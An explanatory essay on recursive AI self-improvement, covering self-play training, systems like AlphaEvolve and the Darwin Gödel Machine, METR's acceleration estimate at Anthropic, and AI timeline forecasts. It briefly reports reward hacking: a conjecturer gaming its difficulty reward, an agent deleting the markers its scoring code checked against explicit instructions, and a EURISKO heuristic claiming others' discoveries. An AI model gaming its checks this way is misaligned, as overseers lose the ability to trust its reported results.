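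Writing suitable problems is also harder without a checker. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that a proposer can't judge how difficult its tasks are if it can't measure success, so the tasks may swing between trivial and impossible. The proposer also tends to choose tidy, familiar tasks and avoid things like subtle metaphors.

### Why the gains level off

Most early experiments were too short to show what happens in the long run. Bailey, Wen and colleagues ran theirs for more than 6 billion tokens in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026). They gave a model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each theorem the model had not yet proved, a second copy of the model, called the conjecturer, wrote an easier related theorem for it to practise on.

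When Bailey and colleagues rewarded the conjecturer only for difficulty, it learned to write long conclusions made of many clauses joined by "or". Over 80% of its statements came to take this form, compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and its conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver learned to prove many of these statements, but this did little to help it prove the original theorems. So Bailey and colleagues added a third copy, the guide, to score each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. They projected that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it, a small gain but larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty in their projections.

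The researchers had to teach the guide to recognize good practice problems. They read the problems, noted what was wrong with them and revised the guide's instructions, much as Lenat had supervised EURISKO. But they did this during one test run and then left the system alone, so this work belongs in $A$ in the sum of human work.

R-Zero's questions deteriorated in a similar way. Yu and colleagues measured the questions' variety by counting different two-word phrases, and the score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but only because the questions had become much longer, and long questions contain more different phrases. In experiments with Lean, a proposer learned to copy the example proofs it saw, until *CompassPlay* (2026) gave extra weight to new ones. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls superficial variety the "Diversity Illusion" and considers it a major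 cause of collapse.

A better proposer, the model that sets the problems, can't make up for bad marking of the solver's answers. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compared seven training arrangements on tasks in Python and in a tiny artificial language that rules out quirks of Python. When the solver marked its own answers, training collapsed faster if the proposer had access to the correct ones. A plausible reason is that such a proposer can seek out questions the solver gets wrong, and the solver is then rewarded for agreeing with its own errors. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes collapse as the default outcome whenever rewards no longer reflect reality or bad problems get into the training set.

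### What a little human material adds

Yu and colleagues wanted to know how much human help would keep R-Zero on course. Their version, R-Few, shows the challenger up to five human examples before it writes a question, and gives the solver some human questions to practise on. The examples came from a collection of 232,000 questions gathered from the web. The table gives average scores over nine tests.

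| Training | Human examples | Model with 4 billion weights | Model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the collection | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the collection | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, the whole collection | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The smaller model still did clearly better with the full collection. The larger one did slightly better with 5% of the collection than with all of it, but that lead comes entirely from one set of school competition problems. On the other eight tests, the two versions are almost level. Even so, the larger model got similar results with a twentieth of the human material, which is a large reduction.

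Yu and colleagues also took the human examples from one subject at a time. Mathematics examples helped in many subjects, but each subject's examples generally helped most in that subject. This suggests the $d$ terms can become much smaller without disappearing.

Human writing can also help when nobody prepared it for training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, had one model write entire training environments, of the kind developers now buy, and then learn from them. A simple one might be a word game with a hidden word, six guesses, feedback after each guess and a reward for getting it right. The model also writes a hint for each environment, and part of its reward as designer is

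$$\text{average score with the hint} - \text{average score without it}$$

In one game, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a difference of 0.35. A hint doesn't change the solver's score on a game that is impossible or that it has already mastered. The designer also earned a bonus for games that the solver won about half the time.

Training on these games raised a 30-billion-weight model's average score on eight tests from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on a standard set of hand-built environments raised it to 53.0. Most of the gain from the games was on puzzles that resemble them. The model's score on graduate-level science questions rose by 5.4 points, and its scores on competition mathematics rose by only about one point.

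Before writing each batch, the designer read passages from 15,000 mathematics and science documents. Without these passages, the number of genuinely different environments per hundred dropped from 68 to 4, and the average test score reached only 53.5. At one point the designer wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. It could apparently build environments but not keep generating new ideas for them. The documents are ordinary web pages and textbooks, so they add nothing to the $d$ terms, but the system still depended on human writing after pretraining.

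### New ability, or old ability made reliable

Every system described here starts from a model pretrained on vast amounts of human text. "Zero data" in these papers' titles means no new examples after pretraining. So self-play may be adding ability, or it may only be drawing out ability the model already had from pretraining.

Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning and gave both versions many attempts, so that rare successes would count.

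Yue and colleagues found that further training of pretrained models made success more reliable but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and after further training it solves seven of them 90% of the time and the other three never. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 63%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model will solve only seven.

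Later in 2025, NVIDIA's paper *ProRL* replied that the training had been too short. After longer training on more varied tasks, NVIDIA's model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

The 2026 experiments support both sides. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026), a model prepared for a hard programming problem by writing itself easier ones. One hard problem was to find, for each number in a list, the largest divisor it shares with at least $K - 1$ of the others. The model practised by finding the largest number that divides at least $K$ members of the list. During training, Python checked the practice answers, but nothing checked the answers to the hard problem. The share of correct answers to the hard problems rose by 35 percentage points, even with no verifier for them at the end. The gain was close to zero where the model was initially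 right 10% of the time or less.

Bailey and colleagues got further. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of their theorems unsolved after about 4 million attempts across the whole set, and self-play solved almost a tenth of these in 8 million attempts. The comparison favors self-play because it includes only theorems that the other method had failed to solve, and a second run of ordinary training might have solved a few. But self-play also had a projected ceiling 7% higher on the full set, so luck is unlikely to explain all of its advantage.

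For many purposes, the distinction between drawing out existing ability and adding new ability matters less than it might seem. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. The model could already produce every step before this training, but it failed too often to be useful for proving the theorem. Drawing out existing ability can therefore greatly improve a model in subjects where hard problems are chains of familiar steps, but it can't provide facts that were missing from the pretraining text.

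### Why mathematics and code come first

In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a program can check an integral by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original function. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) used a verifier when generating practice integrals, and its solver beat that of R-Zero, which relied on voting, by 11.7 to 20.3 percentage points on three tests. R-Zero also did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

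Generating problems in Lean is especially simple because the conjecturer only has to write a statement, without an answer or a marking scheme. A false statement wastes some computing but can't earn the solver a reward. There are also always more theorems to prove. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, model mathematics as a network in which related theorems are neighbours. They show that if the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves through it at random can make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. The result depends on assumptions about how well the prover learns from what it has proved, and nobody knows the full structure of the real network.

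Even a perfect proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 problems that a program had translated into Lean, and discarded a third of them because another model classified them as unprovable due to translation errors.

AI systems proved several famous results in autumn 2026. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. A checker could have helped in training, by providing a reward that is hard to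 earn with a wrong proof, and during the search, by letting thousands of agents discard failed attempts without a mathematician reading them.

There is no public account of how much each of these mattered, how many of the training problems people wrote, or whether the models wrote any themselves. The proofs are therefore weak evidence for self-play, though they are strong evidence of what AI can do in a field with a checker. People had also posed both questions decades earlier. A checker can confirm a proof but can't determine which theorems are worth proving, as the conjecturer's strings of "or" clauses illustrate.

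### Problems that only the world can set

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that most valuable skills can't grow this way. Reed thinks that models get good at what they practise, and that for most work there is nothing to practise on. Programmers put their actual work online as code, but other people mostly post descriptions and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", Reed writes, meaning that no public archive records, step by step, how founders raise money from investors. Learning faster from data doesn't help a model when the data don't exist.

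Reed doubts that simulation could supply the new problems AI needs for training. Researchers sealed in a data centre could tell whether a new model scored better on their restaurant test, but not whether it was better at running a restaurant. Even in programming, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. Some information also does not exist until people act, such as what customers will pay for a product nobody has sold yet. Reed compares this with spending weeks planning for a twelve-hour board game, only for the other players to ruin the plan within minutes. New problems would therefore have to come from using AI in the real economy, which is slow and expensive.

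The best reply is that a machine able to learn on the job, as Patel notes people do, would not need to practise beforehand. Reed anticipates this and asks how isolated researchers could choose between learning methods without a varied set of real problems. But they could test whether a model picks up an unfamiliar programming language, a game it has never seen, or the habits of a firm whose records they had kept out of its training, without having every job in the data centre. *SPADE* modestly supports this reply, since practice on invented games improved scores on science questions, though those questions are much closer to the games than running a restaurant is.

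Contact with the world also need not be slow for every task. If a company deploys 100,000 copies of a model for one day, together they gather about 274 years of experience, but none of it shows effects that take longer than a day to appear. Reed's argument is therefore much stronger for drug trials and political careers than for answering customers' questions.

A long experiment could show how far self-made training can go. A developer would take a pretrained model, cut it off from new human text and problems, and let it train on problems it writes itself for at least ten times as long as Bailey and colleagues did. One test would use problems that the original model had failed 100,000 times each. After that many failures in a row, the model's true success rate on a problem is very likely below 0.003% ($3/N$ for $N$ failures), so regular success after training would be hard to explain by ability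 the original model already had. A second test would use work that no program can check, such as advising clients with complicated tax affairs, and specialists would judge the results. If scores on both tests kept rising, a system that already knows something could go on learning without new human lessons. If only the first score rose, self-play would be a way to master subjects where a program can check the work, and people would still have to supply lessons or feedback in other subjects.

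## How far AI systems now improve AI systems

A model that writes its own practice problems still learns by a method that people designed. A seed AI would improve the method too. In Yudkowsky's 2001 plan, it would understand and rewrite its own source code. No leading system works like this, partly because a language model's abilities are mostly in its billions of weights rather than in source code. Neither its developers nor the model can read those weights the way a programmer reads a program.

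AI systems can, however, edit what surrounds the weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks) as a model plus a scaffold, made up of its instructions, memory, tools and controlling code. Changes to the scaffold are quick and easy to undo. Changing the model means training it further, which is slower, but the improvement can help with many tasks. Ren and colleagues think language models have made self-modification much more practical. Earlier programs had to search through low-level code or raw weights for a useful change, whereas a language model can, for example, add "run the tests before you finish" to its own instructions.

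Models also help their developers build the next model by writing training code and running experiments. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei defined "recursive self-improvement" as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This is a much looser idea than Yudkowsky's. Any useful research tool fits it to some degree, so the important questions are how much of the work the AI does and whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier.

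### Three systems that improved a piece of AI

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) combines language models with trial and selection. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. The models propose edits, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more edits. One task was to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. The standard method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

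DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. It made one heavily used routine 23% faster, which shortened total training time by 1%. Those figures imply that the routine had taken up only about a twentieth of the time. The resulting feedback loop is weak. DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and said that each cycle took months.

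The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, is closer to the original idea because the program edits itself. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but tests its changes instead of proving that they will help. The first version was a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, a language model analyzed the record of a failed attempt at a programming problem and proposed a change, which the agent made to its own code. The system tested the new agent and archived it if it still worked. Over 80 rounds, the agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The self-editing contributed to the improvement, since the agents improved less when Zhang and colleagues had the first version do all the editing.

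In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. The scoring code checked the agents' records for certain markers. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against explicit instructions. Lenat had met the same problem in EURISKO, where one heuristic put its own name on other heuristics' discoveries.

Oh and colleagues at DeepMind had a machine design a learning rule. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people decide what a network should adjust its predictions towards, as they did in the formula for AlphaGo Zero. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), a second network makes that decision. It looks at what a game-playing agent has recently done, predicted and earned, and it sets targets for the agent's next update. If $\phi$ stands for the weights of this second network,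 $w$ for those of the agent and $R$ for the reward the agent goes on to earn, then

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial w} \cdot \frac{\partial w}{\partial \phi}$$

The last factor measures how a change in the rule would alter the agent's weights, and the factor before it measures how those weights affect the reward. Their product shows which way to adjust the rule. Oh and colleagues also gave the agent some predictions with no assigned meaning, and how to use them was learned as part of the rule.

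| System | What it changed | Result | What people fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program | 48 multiplications instead of 49; Gemini's training 1% shorter | The problem, the starting program, the scoring function, the language models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The scaffold around a language model | From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench; from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages | The model's weights, the test problems, the way of choosing which agent to modify next |
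| Oh and colleagues' rule | How a game-playing agent learns | Better than MuZero on a set of games it had not seen | The games and rewards, the general form of the networks, the method for improving the rule |

All three did work that belongs in $A$, the human work of designing the system. For example, a person had always supplied the learning rule, even when a program learned without human games. Lenat had pruned EURISKO's results himself, but nobody needed to prune the results of these three, because people wrote the scoring in advance and the computer applied it.

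But the gains did little to improve the process that produced them. The learning rule did not improve the method that had found it. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its language model, so it could only make better use of abilities the model already had. Its target was SWE-bench, the test in which OpenAI later found many faulty problems.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

It is harder to measure whether AI is speeding up a whole company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to do so at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and reported the result in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and studied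 data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The index included models that Anthropic never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place these on the same timeline as the public models by using the date on which most employees got access. METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

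The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Taking other evidence into account, most of the team settled on "around twice", but said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

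METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Taking the old pace as 1 and the new one as 2, the 80% guess means that Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without AI's contribution to the acceleration. AI would then be multiplying the pace by

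$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.7$$

The same sum gives about 1.2 if the new pace is 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3.

Anthropic's staff felt a much larger effect. In informal polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, but they need not contradict its estimate. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

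$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/12}$$

This comes to about 1.7 when $f$ is 0.44. So both figures could be right if AI greatly speeds up a little under half of what progress depends on. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. They still have to wait for training runs, and many experiments lead nowhere. Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Engelbart's tools, except that Engelbart's software did none of the thinking.

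A doubled pace could come from one exceptional model, a better research tool, or improvements that feed on each other. In *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, Zinner (2026) asks which is happening. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year. A single exceptional model could add 10 points once, so the index would rise by 20 this year and 10 the next. A permanently better research tool would make it rise by 20 every year. Compounding improvements might make it rise by 20, then 40, then 80. The first year's rise is the same in all three cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

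Anthropic's reports had suggested a one-time jump due to a model called Claude Mythos Preview, but newer, unreleased models led METR to consider a lasting change more likely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But this is a judgement about what could happen, and one year of faster progress is too little to show that compounding has started.

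Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, used it on more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

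Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster. If so, there are methods behind the acceleration that others could copy, which fits METR's conclusion. This is weak support, though, because a company would have commercial reasons to keep such details secret even if they mattered little.

### A threshold met by expectation

Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its share sale that it had reached a threshold in its safety policy for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold can be met in two ways. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress has doubled, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. The doubling counts only if automated research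 plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The second condition applies if Anthropic either observes or expects such a doubling. Anthropic said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

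Acting on a forecast is sensible because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research that caused it. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. In August it had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from a private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that the models of mid-July might plausibly have crossed the threshold already, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. After reading METR's report and the policy, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment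 and did not see the redacted material.

Nobody can measure the pace of research well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and little depends on whether the true figure is just above or just below the threshold. The condition about the future in Anthropic's statement matters more. By declaring the threshold met, the company committed itself to the view that acceleration will probably increase, which is close to a forecast of compounding. It did not say which future models it had in mind, how much faster they would make its research, or when.

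### Choosing what to try

All these measurements concern what METR calls well-specified tasks. Researchers also have to choose a question, notice which results matter and drop ideas that aren't working. Chan and Huamani report that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade.

The index behind METR's estimate is only a rough guide to such work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considers the link between benchmark scores and wider ability uncertain, and notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. A benchmark is saturated when models get nearly all of it right, so further improvement hardly shows in the score.

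Brinsa points out that even when an experiment has a clear result, the researcher still has to decide what to try next. An AI could therefore be very good at running experiments without being good at choosing them.

Small differences in judgement matter more when someone has to choose repeatedly. Suppose a laboratory has eight proposals, can afford only one, and picks it by a knockout with three rounds. If one judge picks the better of two proposals 80% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, the best proposal survives their knockouts with probabilities of

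$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.6^3 \approx 0.22$$

Choosing at random would give about 0.13. An AI that sets up experiments 12 times faster could still waste most of that advantage by choosing poor ones.

An AI with poor judgement can still do well if testing each idea takes little time and computing power. Most of AlphaEvolve's edits can be useless as long as the computer scores each one and keeps the best. But people chose the problems and wrote the scoring functions, so its success is little evidence that an AI could find problems worth solving.

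### Whether anyone has to understand the system

Yudkowsky expected a seed to succeed because it would understand its own design. The systems built so far mostly succeed by trying changes and measuring the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked without a theory of why an editing tool would help, and Oh and colleagues had to study their learning rule afterwards to find out what its unlabelled predictions were for. So an AI can improve a system that neither it nor anyone else fully understands, just as people have built language models without a theory of intelligence.

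But trial and measurement can be very expensive. Suppose two versions of an agent each solve about half of a set of problems, and somebody wants to know whether a one-point difference between them is real. Requiring the difference to be twice its standard error gives

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.25 + 0.25}{n}} = 0.01 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n = 20{,}000$$

attempts for each version. (Giving both versions the same problems would reduce this somewhat.) A developer can afford that for short programming problems. It cannot afford anything like it when each trial is the full training of a leading model, so it tests ideas on small models first. Some of the best design changes help much more at large scale, as the transformer did, and a blind search among small models could reject them. Somebody then needs an idea of which results will carry over. This is an understanding of how training works, the kind that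 people needed to make neural networks succeed at all.

The AI could supply that understanding, and Yudkowsky's four levels of skill help judge how close it is to doing so. When AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training routine faster, it was working at the first level, speeding up code, though it did this better than an ordinary compiler. Its new multiplication method belongs at the third level, inventing algorithms. No published result shows an AI at the fourth level, understanding how its whole design produces intelligence. People don't understand language models that well either, so an AI might surpass its builders without reaching the fourth level.

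Understanding matters more when a score stops measuring what it was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues caught the agent that removed its markers because they could read its edited code and trace its ancestry. They would have had much more trouble if the trick had been in the weights. Anthropic similarly warned in its filing that, as Claude does more of the work, the company could lose sight of processes that become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control", as Zinner quotes it. Anthropic plans to record its critical development work and have AI check the records for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. That would help if the monitoring AI is reliable, which is hard to establish without understanding it.

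### What is still missing from a seed

Several features of a seed AI now exist. AI systems can write and test changes to the software that trains AI, improve their own scaffolds, and discover learning rules that work on unfamiliar games. At Anthropic, they seem to usefully speed up the development of their successors. None of this required people to hand-code what those successors will know.

AI systems most obviously lack independence. METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to Chan and Huamani. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to being able to replace its research staff. It is also unclear how well models can decide what is worth trying, and they mostly stop learning once their developers release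 them.

What now improves itself is also much bigger than the seed in the original argument. It is a whole company, including its researchers, chips, models, text and expert-made problems. Hanson argued that better tools come from many contributions by a large community, and the current process looks more like that than like one clever group writing a small program. The models' share of the work could keep growing until people are no longer necessary, but the seed would then be the product of an industry.

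In the earlier formula, each improvement leads the AI to find $k$ more, and the question is whether $k$ has reached 1. A faster pace of progress can't settle this while people are still making improvements of their own. Stronger evidence would come from an AI that chose the research, prepared the data and trained its successor while people supplied only computing power and safety checks, if the successor then did the same. With $k$ at 0.5, the generations might gain 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and never more than 20 in total, but the first gain would be the same as in a series of 10, 10 and 10. The test is therefore whether a second or third generation gains at least as much as the one before from the same amount of computing. Outsiders should choose the benchmarks after training ends and include work with no automatic score, since otherwise the system might be improving only at the benchmarks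 used to develop it.

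## What each view implies for timelines

If people have to supply an AI's knowledge field by field, its arrival date depends on how big the job is and how many people work on it. Let $n$ be the number of domains, $c$ the work each would take on its own, $s$ the share of that work that transfer saves, and $E$ the work people do in a year. The job then takes

$$T = \frac{n \, c \, (1 - s)}{E} \text{ years}$$

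If each of 1,000 domains takes 100 person-years and transfer saves half the work, 1,000 people would need 50 years, or less than eleven if the workforce grows by 30% a year. Cyc's completion date was just as sensitive to staffing. The project ended about 4,700 person-years short of the 100 million assertions Lenat thought it needed. Finishing would have taken another 94 years at its average of 50 person-years per year, but in principle only five with 1,000 people. So someone who believes in hand-encoding should expect a late date only if they expect no one to fund a much larger effort.

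If a seed works, the number of domains drops out of the sum:

$$T = W + S$$

Here $W$ is the wait until somebody builds the seed, and $S$ is the time the seed then needs to become comparable to a human.

On the view that intelligence must be understood first, the wait $W$ depends on how many insights are missing and how often researchers find them. If ten are missing and researchers find one per decade, the wait is a century. In 2008 Hanson asked how many insights AI would need and how often they occur, and nobody can say with any confidence. Deutsch thought one more idea might be enough, but it could come next year or never. Supporters of general learning usually get their dates by extending the trend in some measured ability until it reaches the human level.

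### Hanson's two to four centuries

Hanson estimated the size of the remaining job without counting domains. In 2012 he went to an AI conference and compared the field with the one he had known two decades earlier, as Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, recalls. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges considered 26.7% of the sentences true, and thought 7.9% described something important in the video. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive" given the difficulty of the problem. He guessed that in twenty years his own area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance takes

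$$\frac{20}{0.10} = 200 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{20}{0.05} = 400 \text{ years}$$

Twenty of those years had already passed. Hanson concluded that at least a century remained, and perhaps a great many.

Until 2017 he kept asking other researchers the question, mostly people with twenty years in their field. He asked them to judge the field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. The last column of the table extends each answer at a constant pace.

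| Researcher | Field | Progress in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction (problems like timetabling) | Already past human level | 0 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
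| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

The estimate doesn't require anyone to write knowledge by hand. But it treats the fields as separate jobs, each progressing at its own steady rate, as they would if people were encoding the knowledge by hand.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compared the roughly fifteen answers Hanson collected with a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The survey asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their area had covered since they started working in it. AI Impacts projected each answer forward at a constant rate and took the median date, assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level.

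| Group | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 36 |
| At least 20 years in their field | 142 |
| At least 10 years | 86 |
| Less than 10 years | 24 |
| Answers about machine learning as a whole | 32 |

A single typical answer gives the figure of 372 years. If someone said in 2012 that 20 years of work had achieved 5% of the progress needed, the total would be 400 years. AI Impacts would then subtract the 20 years already worked and the 8 years from 2012 to 2020.

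Experience explains part of the gap between the surveys, though only eight people in the 2016 survey had worked in their field for twenty years. AI Impacts suggested that most of the progress may have been recent, or that newcomers may overrate what they have seen. Recent progress alone can produce a gap like this. Suppose a field covers 1% of the distance in five years, then 2%, 4% and 8% in the next three five-year periods. A veteran has seen 15% covered in twenty years and expects the rest to take another 113 years. A colleague who arrived five years ago, when 93% remained, has seen 8% covered and expects the rest to take another 53 years. If the pace keeps doubling, the field will finish in 13 years, far sooner than either researcher expects, even though both reported past progress correctly.

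Two-thirds of the researchers in the 2016 survey said that progress in their area was accelerating, as did four of the nine people whose views on this Hanson recorded. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes a mistake in reading benchmark scores. When a score rises at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects a score of 10% to rise next to 12% has misread the trend.

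The longest estimate also has a strange implication about computing. In the two decades before 2012, the computing available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If "the same pace" includes the same growth in computing, then 372 more years would multiply it by

$$1000^{372/20} \approx 10^{56}$$

No physically possible computer could supply $10^{56}$ times as much computing as researchers had in 2012, and evolution needed vastly less to produce human brains. Progress might be slower than Hanson assumed if computing stopped growing much earlier, but it is hard to believe that human-level AI needs anything like that much. Hanson can't easily reply that computing is irrelevant, since he has suggested that better algorithms mostly become possible when hardware improves.

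### What happened in those fields

Cardie's answer put human-level language in 2093. Henry Kautz said in 2016 that language had come 10% of the way, which implies 2196, though he had noticed acceleration in the previous five years. Less than ten years later, language models could translate, summarise and hold long conversations. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in a 2018 lecture that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people" (quoted in Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, excerpted in Fortune, 2026).

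AI also improved at analogy faster than Mitchell's 5% implied. In 2023 the psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of their analogy problems. Mitchell and a colleague then changed the problems, for example by shuffling the alphabet in letter puzzles. People still did well, but the models of the time did much worse. AI had made great progress, though less than the original scores suggested.

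Progress on explanation is harder to judge. Models can explain almost anything fluently, but Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it added 36 and 59. If Husfeldt meant explanations that accurately describe the system giving them, much progress is still needed.

Hanson's respondents look least mistaken about robots. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027, AI systems will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Fifteen years after Hanson began asking, this is still a forecast, and only about a simple household chore. Even so, Dollar's answer implies a date after 3900, although Dollar had also noticed acceleration.

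Pretraining on text improved language, analogy and explanation together, without a separate research programme for each. Hanson's method did not account for a single advance that speeds up many fields, so it would have been too pessimistic even if every expert had measured past progress perfectly.

### How long a seed would take

Suppose that someone has built a working seed, that its first round of self-improvement takes 12 months, and that each later round takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. All the rounds together take

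$$12 + 8.4 + 5.88 + \dots = \frac{12}{1 - 0.7} = 40 \text{ months}$$

If the rounds don't shrink, the total time has no such limit, since each round adds another year. The seed still improves, but at a steady pace.

A finite total doesn't mean the machine becomes infinitely capable after 40 months. To get a date, a forecaster also has to guess how many rounds the machine needs (the table uses ten).

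| Length of each round | Time for ten rounds | Limit if rounds never stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times the last | 39 months | 40 months |
| 0.9 times the last | 78 months | 120 months |
| 0.7 times the last, but never under 3 months | 48 months | None |
| Same as the last | 120 months | None |
| 1.2 times the last | 312 months | None |

The three-month minimum could represent a training run that nobody can shorten. The minimum adds only nine months to the ten rounds, but it removes the sudden finish because the seed improves at a steady pace from the fifth round on.

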